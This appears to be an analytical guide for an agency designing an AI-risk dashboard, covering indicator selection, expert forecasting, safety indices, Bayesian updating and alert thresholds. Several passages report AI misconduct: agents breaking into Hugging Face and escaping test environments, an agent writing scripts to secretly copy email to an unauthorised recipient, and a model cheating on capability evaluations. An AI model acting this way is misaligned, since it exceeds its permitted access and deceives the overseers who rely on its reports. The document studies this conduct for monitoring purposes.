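Scores for single questions can't be added together. A duplicate of indicator A would score 5.3% by itself but add nothing once the team had A. To see how questions combine, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of outcomes for four high-scoring questions. The group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. Multiplying the four ratios in the table, excluding the one for the revenue question, would give a factor of more than 1,000, which is far too high because the events overlap as evidence. The agency should therefore choose its best indicator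 first and then ask how much each remaining candidate would add to it.

### How stable the scores are

One person accounts for most of the second-place score. This superforecaster put the chance that AI systems would shut people out of basic activities at 0.5%, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those answers score 25% of the maximum under the logarithmic formula and would score 4.9% under variance. The other seven people's scores averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. By a rough calculation, replacing the 25% with that average would cut the interview questions' advantage from ninefold to about sixfold.

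McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but this person's view was not stable. In the quick round two months earlier, the identically worded question had scored 1.8% for the same forecaster. The pathogen question's score fell instead, from 43% to 1.2%, though its wording had changed between the rounds.

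Other people's answers also changed between the quick and careful rounds. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the quick and careful scores was 0.03, or practically none. The revenue question had a value of zero in the quick round, based on every forecaster's answers, but ranked second among the 2030 questions in the careful round. For the later dates, the overall correlation was 0.99, probably because one forecaster repeated an extreme score. Among the questions outside the top two, it was between 0.1 and 0.4.

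No question scored significantly higher than another in either period after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The study therefore provides some evidence for the interview method but almost none for the exact ranking of the questions. The quick round also looks like a poor way to save time.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows how good people are at conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues note that few experiments have tested this, and that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years. They suggest returning to the participants as questions resolve, mainly from 2030, to see whether they change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

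Some questions could resolve sooner. One resolves as a yes if a leading company publicly reports that one of its most advanced AI systems behaved deceptively. The superforecasters put the chance of a yes at 32% in 2023, and the experts put it at 66%. A team that wants to reuse this question should first check whether a company's disclosure has already met its criteria, because the question would then no longer work as an indicator.

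### When readers start from different risks

Value of information depends on who is making the forecast. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical about the risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

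At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

The participants then looked for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds. One of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. For example, the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A dashboard covering the next few years will not settle such a long-term disagreement, and the agency should not promise that it will.

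The groups also ranked different indicators highest. The concerned participants would learn most from progress or failure in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics would learn most from seeing lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI systems harmfully seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many ordinary capabilities would change few minds in either group.

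Evaluations of dangerous capabilities mattered to both. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do such things as replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding. An illustrative pair of readers shows how one indicator can serve both:

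| | Current risk | Probability of firing | Risk if it fires | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reader | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Concerned reader | 20% | 60% | 24% | 14% |

If the indicator fires, the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold, while the concerned reader's hardly changes. If it does not fire, the concerned reader's estimate falls by six points and the sceptic's by half a point. The agency should therefore report both when a dangerous capability appears and when it does not. It also needs to record how many models the evaluators tested, because finding nothing is weak evidence if they tested few or none.

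McCaslin and colleagues found a similar split when they put some of their questions to 11 concerned experts, with four to six answering each one. These are shares of the maximum value:

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| No aligned AI system with general abilities exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches graduate students in a broad test by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
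| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI systems keep many people from basic activities | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Extinction-level pathogens look possible and affordable | 1.37% | 0.18% |

Averaging the two columns would put the question about aligned AI first, at 7.5%, although the superforecasters would learn almost nothing from it. Ranking candidates by the lower of their two scores would be fairer for a public dashboard. The shutdown question would then come first, at 1.59%, followed by the question about basic activities. The agency could fill four of its five places this way and reserve the fifth for a question that matters greatly to only one side.

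The two studies are not independent. The eight superforecasters had already taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the experts came from its list of possible participants, so agreement between the studies about what each side values may partly reflect the same people giving the same answers. The case for dangerous-capability evaluations is still reasonable, because it rests on an understandable difference in how the two sides treat evidence. It also favours the agency's hacking series over a broad capability index, if the tests measure something close to real attacks.

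### Warning events that lower the risk

A warning event can have a high value of information whether it would raise or lower the forecast risk. Will Aldred, a reader of the institute's summary, was surprised that the experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems shut many people out of basic activities than if they didn't. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also alarm governments and companies into acting, and he saw no obvious reason to expect the first effect to outweigh the second. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding any behaviour that gave a warning.

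The Forecasting Research Institute replied that few experts had answered the question, and that these experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful response. It also reported that the adversarial collaboration had asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills many people or causes great damage. The concerned group would lower its estimate of catastrophe if those happened, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

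The wording of the questions probably adds to the confusion. The expert who proposed the event about basic activities had specified that the response would be insufficient, but the final question left this out, so each forecaster had to guess how society would react. Another expert proposed an event in which a major AI disaster led the United States, China and others to cooperate closely. The final question kept the cooperation, as an international body with a budget of at least $20 million, but left out the disaster.

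An important event can appear worthless when the two effects cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that the current risk is 5%, a serious incident has a 30% chance of happening, and governments are equally likely to respond strongly or weakly.

| Outcome | Probability | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 70% | 5% |
| Incident and strong response | 15% | 2% |
| Incident and weak response | 15% | 8% |

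Averaged over both responses, the risk after an incident is 5%, the same as without one, so tracking incidents alone has a value of zero. If the team also tracks the response, the expected reduction in variance is 0.15 × 0.03² + 0.15 × 0.03² = 0.00027, which is 0.6% of the maximum and nearly three times the value of indicator B.

The top-ranked question in the superforecasters' list already works this way. A yes requires both a million deaths and an ineffective response, so it would clearly be bad news. For its own indicators, the agency could record the incident and the response separately and ask forecasters to estimate the risk under each combination.

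Separating them answers only part of the objection. Forecasters still have to guess what a strong response would achieve, and a hasty law could do harm. The response may also take years, but the agency has to decide on the day of the incident whether to raise an alert. Dangerous systems that avoid detection would produce neither an incident nor a response.

If forecasters lower their estimates because they expect the authorities to act, the authorities may see the lower estimates and fail to act. The agency should therefore decide whether to raise an alert based on an estimate of the risk that assumes nobody will respond. The overall forecast, which allows for a likely response, is better suited to tracking the risk over time.

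### A smaller version for the agency

McCaslin and colleagues say the method's main drawback is the labour it requires, and they recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. The agency can save more time by using the method after it has removed candidates that fail the minimum requirements and scored the rest against weighted criteria. That might leave ten of the forty candidates, which would take a forecaster a little over three hours at 20 minutes each, compared with more than 13 hours for all forty.

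The team should include both sceptical and concerned forecasters and publish each person's score alongside the group's mean and median. If a candidate ranks first because of one person's score, the team can ask that person to explain it, then repeat the question a few weeks later. There is a stronger case for including a candidate that stays near the top in both rounds than one with a single very high score.

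The results could replace the relevance rating in the earlier scoring table. Individual answers vary so much that the results support only a rough grouping into high, middling and negligible value. The team has to repeat the exercise at least once a year, because an indicator loses its value as forecasters become sure that it will fire.

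## Combining expert judgement with measured data

After the forecasting exercise, the agency has expert opinions and measured data on each remaining candidate indicator. It has to combine them, because a score on a hacking test isn't an estimate of risk, and an expert's estimate soon goes out of date. Experts can read and grade the evidence, choose the parts of a formula that combines the measurements, or state a probability in advance and revise it as data arrive.

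### Experts grade the evidence

The Future of Life Institute uses the grading approach in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, it used 37 indicators in six domains. It kept 35 from the previous edition, so that readers could follow changes over time, and added one on companies' responses to serious incidents and one on military use.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers look at | Best grade of any company |
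|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts test a model before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the company sets measurable risk thresholds | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
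| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes its models' standing instructions | B+ |

The institute chose indicators for which it could find evidence of differences between the companies. For example, firms rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, so the institute looked instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. That is a reasonable substitute, but a company could assess those risks thoroughly and still protect its weights poorly.

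The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

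Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and journalism, preferring the companies' own documents where they could. They had emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April. SaferAI, which produced the 65-criterion assessment of safety policies, supplied indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain but left the scoring to the panel.

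The staff arranged all this in grading sheets. One from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists which biology tests a company ran, how it set up the model for them and whether it compared the results with human experts. The 2026 sheets also summarise Chinese regulation. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary pledges, partly because they are subject to binding rules instead, and a reviewer who didn't know this might mark them down unfairly.

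Seven experts received the sheets and gave companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, using absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. An indicator that every company fails can therefore still lower grades. For instance, no company had run trials of how far its flagship model helps people cause harm. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On a scale where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0, Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33.

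The reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. Suppose a company deserves 3.0 for its benchmark results and 1.0 for its record of incidents. A reviewer who gives the benchmarks 70% of the weight would grade it 2.4, and one who gives them 30% would grade it 1.6. Their average is 2.0, the same as for a company that deserves 2.0 on both indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a 2.0 agreed.

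This freedom affected how the panel treated military work. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly considered it only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military use. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms, so the effect on the ranking was probably small. But a panel that had to grade each indicator separately would have found it harder to apply an indicator to only one company.

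The overall grades also look more exact than they are. OpenAI scored 2.28, and C+ begins at 2.3. The report's results table gives the company a C, down from C+ in the previous edition, but the report's text gives it a C+. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, each company would have had 42 grades, and raising three of OpenAI's by 0.3 each would have added about 0.02 to its score, enough for a C+. In practice there were fewer grades, so each one counted for more.

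The institute acknowledges other limitations. It can't verify what companies say and has to assume official reports are true. It often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate current harm, and the panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements.

Timing is also a problem. Axios covered the index on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The panel had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, crediting the breadth of its tests and its use of outside testers. The panel may well have been right about that, but a broad set of tests can still run in an environment that agents can escape.

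The panel could take account of facts with no number attached, which a formula could not easily have done. Reviewers discussed lawsuits over users' suicides alongside good benchmark scores, and one treated passing the benchmarks as only basic functionality. The agency could use the same approach to assess company conduct, perhaps twice a year. It should ask each reviewer to write down the weights they used, and it should publish the range of grades without names.

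### A formula whose parts experts choose

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform works mostly from test results. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The method has three stages:

1. The platform runs models through the same benchmarks. Some measure abilities that could do harm, such as exploiting flaws in software. Others measure safety, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards.
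2. The results in each domain give the model a capability score and a safety score.
3. The two scores together give a risk index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

A simple formula of this kind, with an invented setting *k*, shows where judgement comes in:

risk = capability × (1 − k × safety ÷ 100)

Here *k* is the share of the measured safety that would survive a determined attacker. The models are illustrative too.

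| | Capability | Safety | Risk if k = 1 | Risk if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 90 | 8 | 44 |
| Model B | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

If the safeguards hold completely, B is much more dangerous than A. If only half their effect survives, A is slightly more dangerous, and the order changes when *k* is about 0.58. None of the benchmarks in the calculation gives a value for *k*. This problem is most serious for open-weight models, because users can train them further and may remove their refusals. Concordia AI found open-weight and proprietary models broadly similar in both capability and safety, with a notable difference only in biological risks. But an open-weight model may still be less safe than a proprietary model with the same safety score, because its users can switch the safeguards off.

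Over the year, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than others but about equally safe, which raised their risk.

A running maximum can't fall, even if later models are safer. This makes sense for open-weight models, because people can keep using an old, dangerous one. But the maximum is a poor guide to the typical new model, and trends differed between developers. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early in three domains and then fell, while Grok's loss-of-control index rose sharply. The agency would want to see the maximum and the typical value side by side.

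The choice of benchmark can change the conclusion even when two benchmarks appear to measure the same thing. SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio both test whether models refuse harmful biological requests, but 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the requests on SciKnowEval, compared with only 15% of the models on SOSBench-Bio.

Weights matter as well, as the best scores on three hacking tests show.

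| Test | Best score a year earlier | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of cyberattacks (WMDP-Cyber) | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Exploiting software flaws (CyberSecEval2) | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| Hacking competitions (CyBench) | 25.0 | 40.0 |

With equal weights, the average rises by 47%, from 49.8 to 73.2. If the knowledge test gets 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the average rises by 38% and ends at 79. If the competitions get 60% instead, it rises by 50% and ends at 60. These are rough calculations and not Concordia AI's index, since different models may hold the three records. But an analyst could truthfully say that hacking ability is at 79 or at 60, depending on whether the experts care more about what models know or what they can do.

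Judgement plays the largest part in the loss-of-control domain. No standard test involves an actual loss of control in the way that a hacking test involves actual hacking, so the platform relies on proxies such as honesty. Concordia AI regards dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty benchmark, and 30% scored below 50. The argument is plausible, but the largest of the four rises, at 50%, is in the domain where harm is measured least directly.

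The 2026 break-ins by Anthropic and OpenAI agents are a reason to treat the low scores with care too. They suggest that a model that refuses a criminal's request may still misbehave when working alone on a long task. They don't refute the 2025 report, because most of the agents were newer than the models in it.

The 2025 figures are also no longer current. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the organisation's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold. When a large rise is reported so soon after a version change, a monitoring team should compare only values from the same version. If it can't, it should ask for older models' scores under the new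 method before treating the rise as a real increase in risk.

An index can also rise a long way without reaching a level that anyone considers dangerous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) used fixed warning lines instead of an index, and found that none of the models it evaluated had crossed even its lower line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research.

Guesswork can be harder to notice in a formula than in a panel's judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company policy that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for frequency, for duration and speed of onset, and for how easily people can detect and predict the hazard. Disinformation scores 49, which falls to 5 after the company adds a filter that blocks toxic prompts. The filter is supposed to reduce only the likelihood, so the calculation assumes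 that it makes disinformation about ten times less likely. Unless someone tests the filter to check that assumption, the score of 5 is based on opinion.

Concordia AI also works with developers. Five of its staff and three from the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Such ties are common in a small field. Shared benchmarks limit the room for favouritism because other people can rerun them, but the choice of benchmarks and weights leaves more room for it.

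### Data change an expert's starting estimate

Grades and indices don't show how likely the danger is. An expert can estimate that probability and then update it with Bayes' rule, a formula for how far each new piece of evidence should move the estimate.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals already have AI agents that can break into hospital networks unaided. This is her prior, her estimate before seeing the new evidence. Suppose also that an indicator, such as a certain pattern in attack reports, has a 60% chance of firing if criminals have these agents and a 10% chance if they don't. The numbers are illustrative.

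In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be present in 100, and the indicator would fire in 60 of those. It would also fire in 90 of the 900 situations where the danger is absent. The danger is therefore present in 60 of the 150 situations where the indicator fires, so the new estimate, called the posterior, is 60 ÷ 150 = 40%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The indicator is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 times as likely to fire if the danger is present, so its firing multiplies the odds by 6:

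1 to 9 × 6 = 6 to 9, which is 40%

If the indicator stays silent, the estimate falls to 4.7%.

The result depends heavily on inputs that somebody has to supply:

| Change | Estimate after the indicator fires |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Prior of 1% instead of 10% | 6% |
| Prior of 30% | 72% |
| Probability of a false alarm 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 25% |
| Probability of a false alarm 0.05 | 57% |

The agency can often estimate the false-alarm rate from its own records by counting how often the indicator fired in periods that later proved harmless. The 0.6 is harder to estimate. If the danger has never occurred, there are no cases to count, so experts have to supply the figure.

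People may also disagree about what a measurement means. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted the effects of AI that speeds up AI research. The organisers wanted to learn how to interpret test results in this area, because people disagreed significantly about what the results implied. In the example, a sceptic might think the attack pattern would appear with probability 0.4 even without the danger. Seeing the pattern would then raise his odds of danger by only half, from the same 10% prior to 14%. Both people have reasoned correctly from the same data. Asking them how probable the pattern is with and without the danger, as well as for their final estimate, shows where they differ.

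### Why dashboards count the same evidence twice

Suppose a second indicator of equal strength fires. If it is independent of the first, meaning that neither makes the other more likely once we know whether the danger is present, the odds rise by another factor of 6 and become 36 to 9, or 80%. If the second indicator only repeats the first one's evidence, the estimate should stay at 40%.

Most pairs of sources lie between these extremes. Suppose the second source copies the first in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest.

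| Share of cases in which the second source copies the first | Estimate after both fire |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One in five | 62% |
| Half | 49% |
| All | 40% |

Even partial copying removes much of the extra evidence. Two independent indicators would both raise a false alarm only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the second copies the first half the time, that rises to 5.5%, because the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms. Five indicators that all copied one source would still justify a probability of only 40%, but someone who treated them as independent would calculate 99.9%.

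Counting a copied indicator as independent evidence also causes false reassurance. If two independent indicators are not triggered, the probability falls from 10% to 2.1%, but if one is a copy of the other, it falls only to 4.7%.

Dashboards make it easy to count the same evidence twice because they display each indicator separately and don't show where the data came from. A reader who sees four red boxes may take them as four independent warnings, even when several share one source, as MIT's incident tracker and the AI Incident Database do. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's evidence on safety policies, so a company that does badly in both assessments may have one weakness rather than two. A single document from a developer can supply a capability score, a line in a grading sheet and a week of news stories. Anthropic and OpenAI do well in both the AI Safety Index and Concordia AI's platform,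 but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both use safety benchmarks.

The agency can reduce the problem by grouping indicators by the origin of their evidence and updating once per group. Where the sources of two indicators overlap only partly, it can ask an expert how likely the second indicator is to fire given that the first has, both if the danger is present and if it isn't. If she answers 0.8 and 0.55, the second indicator multiplies the odds by about 1.45 instead of 6, which gives the 49% in the table. Her answers will be rough, but they are better than the 0.6 and 0.1 that the calculation would otherwise use by default.

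### Checking experts against what happened

Data can also show how well experts forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which participants predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tests by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours.

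| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| General public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast and made up 1.6 of the 1.9 hours of increase that the experts had expected for the whole period, with more than seven months left. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few people may have known the result when they answered.

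The experts' forecast was below the existing trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days means doubling every 216 days, whereas METR had estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. If 80% horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizons behind that estimate, the trend would lead to about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The panel was therefore predicting a marked slowdown, though its members may not have realised it.

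The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents another LEAP survey, which covered AI's effects on AI research. The panel forecast a score of 14% on one coding benchmark, and a model later scored 33%. However, the later score came from an earlier set of problems, so nobody can say how much of the difference was forecast error.

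These results justify some distrust of the panel's short-term forecasts of test scores. The agency could print the trend line beside each forecast, ask anyone whose forecast departs from it to explain why, and repeat the questions every few months. It should also prepare for a capability to arrive sooner than the median expert expects.

Two underestimates of AI progress don't justify doubling the panel's estimates of harm. Someone can underestimate how quickly models improve at software tasks and still be right about how slowly hospitals adopt them or how well banks defend themselves. The underestimates also don't show that the people with the highest forecasts are the best forecasters. They are weak evidence because, like two indicators with one source, they share a cause: faster progress in AI would produce both.

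A proper check of experts' calibration needs many resolved questions. If experts give ranges that they expect to contain the answer half the time, about ten of twenty answers should fall inside. If only four do, the experts are probably overconfident, since well-calibrated experts would get four or fewer only about 0.6% of the time. That percentage assumes the questions are independent, so the twenty should cover fraud, regulation and company behaviour as well as test scores.

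Repeated surveys also show whether a panel changes its mind. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half, though the averages can't show which evidence changed people's answers.

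The agency should publish more than the median of a panel's forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. A chart that shows only how far the experts' central estimates differ leaves out about half the variance, so its range will be about 30% too narrow.

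The exact wording of the question belongs there too. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This is a forecast of what panellists will believe, but a headline writer could easily present it as a forecast about the technology itself. The Forecasting Research Institute once had to correct a report because of a question framed this way, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

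### When the panel and the measurement disagree

A measurement should overrule the panel if both concern the same quantity, outsiders can repeat the measurement by a fixed method, and nobody can name a fault in it. For example, once METR has measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, an expert's belief that models can manage only two hours is no longer relevant to the record on that test. The expert may still make the separate claim that the test is a poor guide to real work.

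The distinction matters because many disagreements are of the second type. A high score on a hacking test can't prove wrong a panel that puts the risk of a major attack at 5%, because test results differ from real use. But it can be a reason to ask the panel again.

A panel should overrule a measurement when it can name a specific fault that would have changed the number. METR did this when it declined to rely on any of its three time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. Reassuring figures can have faults too. The AI Safety Index found no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers gave the companies credit for this, while others found little to evaluate. The second group was surely closer to right, since a company with no reporting channel could have no reports for that reason alone, and all three companies got an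 F for governance.

An expert panel should not overrule a measurement just because the result is surprising. Before overruling it, the panel should ask whether it would have raised the same objection to a result it liked. Broken questions in a benchmark, for example, are a flaw whether the score is alarming or comforting.

Sometimes neither side has to win. Suppose a panel estimates that 40% of hospitals take over 30 days to repair known software flaws, with a standard error of 10 points, and an audit of a random sample finds 55%, with a standard error of 5 (illustrative numbers). Weighting each figure by one over its squared error gives the audit four times the panel's weight:

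(1 × 40% + 4 × 55%) ÷ 5 = 52%

This works only if the experts made their estimate before they saw the audit. Otherwise the audit counts twice.

In the other cases the agency should publish both figures and leave them unmerged. For a disputed hacking score, the entry might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured value | 62%, outside evaluator, 3 March |
| Panel's estimate | 45% to 55%, seven experts |
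| Named fault | 12 of the 100 problems had appeared online with solutions |
| What would settle it | A new run without those 12 problems |
| Adjustment lapses | 3 June |

The last date prevents a temporary objection from becoming permanent. If nobody has rerun the test by then, the agency returns to the measured value, with a note about the 12 problems. The agency should also keep a list of its adjustments and compare each with the corrected result when it arrives. If the panel has lowered nine out of ten alarming scores and the reruns mostly confirm the original numbers, the panel's judgement is at fault.

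## What the dashboard should record and when it should raise an alert

Each of the agency's five indicators needs a written entry that lets a newcomer update the figure, judge it and act on it. The people who chose the indicators remember why, but in two years some of them will have left, and a new official will ask why the dashboard shows a hacking score but no count of AI fraud.

The SaferAI-led paper *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI companies keep a register of this kind. For each risk, the register lists a responsible person, the level of risk before and after protective measures, the indicators, and a plan with deadlines. A monitoring agency also has to record where each figure came from and why it chose the indicator. These two sample entries use invented numbers.

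| Field | Incident indicator | Capability indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it serves | Loss of control; also cyberattacks | Weapons and cyberattacks; also dangerous capabilities |
| Exact definition | Cases per month in which an AI agent took a significant action without instructions and broke a limit its operator had set, whether or not anyone suffered harm | Share of 100 private hacking tasks that the best tested model completes without human help and with its safety filters off |
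| Source | Company disclosures and incident databases | An outside evaluator that uses the same tasks and software every quarter |
| Dates | Event, discovery by the company, disclosure | Test on 2 December, with model and software versions |
| Latest value | 6 known cases for November, so about 15 once late reports arrive | 41% |
| Uncertainty | 8 to 26 cases | 31% to 51% |
| Who judged what | Two analysts applied the definition separately, and a third settled one disagreement | The evaluator scored the tasks, and seven experts set the threshold |
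| Threshold | The estimate is double the average of the previous six months, or an agent enters another organisation's systems | The upper end of the range reaches 50% |
| Action and owner | The head of incidents reviews the cases within five working days | The head of cybersecurity commissions an outside review within two weeks |
| Protection required | Every public body can disconnect its AI agents within ten minutes | 80% of hospitals repair known critical flaws within 30 days |
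| Why it outranked others | First with equal weights and never below third; total incident counts mix harm with publicity | Second with equal weights and never below third; at least as good as voice imitation on every criterion |

The estimate of 15 cases assumes, as before, that 40% of a month's cases are known by the end of the following month. The range for the hacking score is 41% ± 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 100), which covers only random variation in which tasks are in the test.

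The hacking indicator has just reached its threshold, at 41%. Campos and colleagues want developers to estimate the upper limit of what a model can do, so that no model crosses a threshold unnoticed. Using the upper limit suits a review, which costs little. For an expensive measure, the agency could require the lower end of the range to be above 50%, which would take a score of about 60%.

Some cases will be hard to classify under the definition. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, Hindustan Times reports. Analysts might disagree about whether writing the scripts was a significant action. The agency should add a ruling to the entry, such as "preparing a forbidden action counts as a near miss", and apply it to older cases too.

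An indicator's source matters as much as its definition. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project with government funding, logged over 300 loss-of-control cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The observatory relies on what users post on X. The attack on Hugging Face became public in the middle of July, so users may just have become more willing to post about disobedient agents. The count is still a useful cross-check because it doesn't depend on companies' willingness to disclose incidents.

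### Pairing each danger with a protection

The "protection required" field comes from Campos and colleagues, who pair each key risk indicator, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, with a key control indicator. The control indicator measures how well the protection works, for example how often testers get past a model's safeguards. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

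In one fictional example, a model scores 60% on CyBench, the set of hacking competitions. The developer must then maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. That 1% is the developer's risk tolerance, the level of risk it has promised not to exceed.

Fixing any two of these quantities determines the third. A simple version of the relationship is

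remaining risk = risk without protection × (1 − share of attacks that the protection stops)

Suppose the tolerance is 1% a year. If the risk without protection is 5%, the protection has to stop 80% of attacks. If a more capable model raises the unprotected risk to 10%, the protection has to stop 90%, and at 50% it has to stop 98%. A developer whose best protection stops only 80% must keep the unprotected risk at or below 5%. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position, because few protections exist against the most serious risks. A developer that can't reach the required protection should pause development.

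Experts can choose the risk threshold by starting from the harm. Campos and colleagues suggest using a Delphi survey to ask experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. Those tasks then become the test, which ties the model's score to an estimate of real-world risk.

The calculation's weak point is the link between the score and the risk, which Campos and colleagues admit is still hard to quantify. The calculation does at least show where people disagree. Someone who thinks the protection stops only half of attacks can enter that figure and get a remaining risk of 2.5%, well above the tolerance.

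A public agency usually can't order a company to secure its models, but it can pair an indicator with a measure of protections it can influence, such as the share of hospitals that repair critical flaws in time. If the hacking score crosses its threshold when that share is already 85%, the review may be short. If only half of hospitals repair flaws in time, the agency has found an urgent problem it can help fix.

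### Who sets thresholds, and what they measure

The experts who set the agency's thresholds may have interests of their own. In the white paper *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The respondents generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

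| Type of threshold | What defines it | Mean agreement that it should exist |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, and which protections would be adequate | 1.13 |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | 1.07 |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the protection | 1.01 |
| Training compute threshold | The amount of calculation used to train a model | 0.28 |

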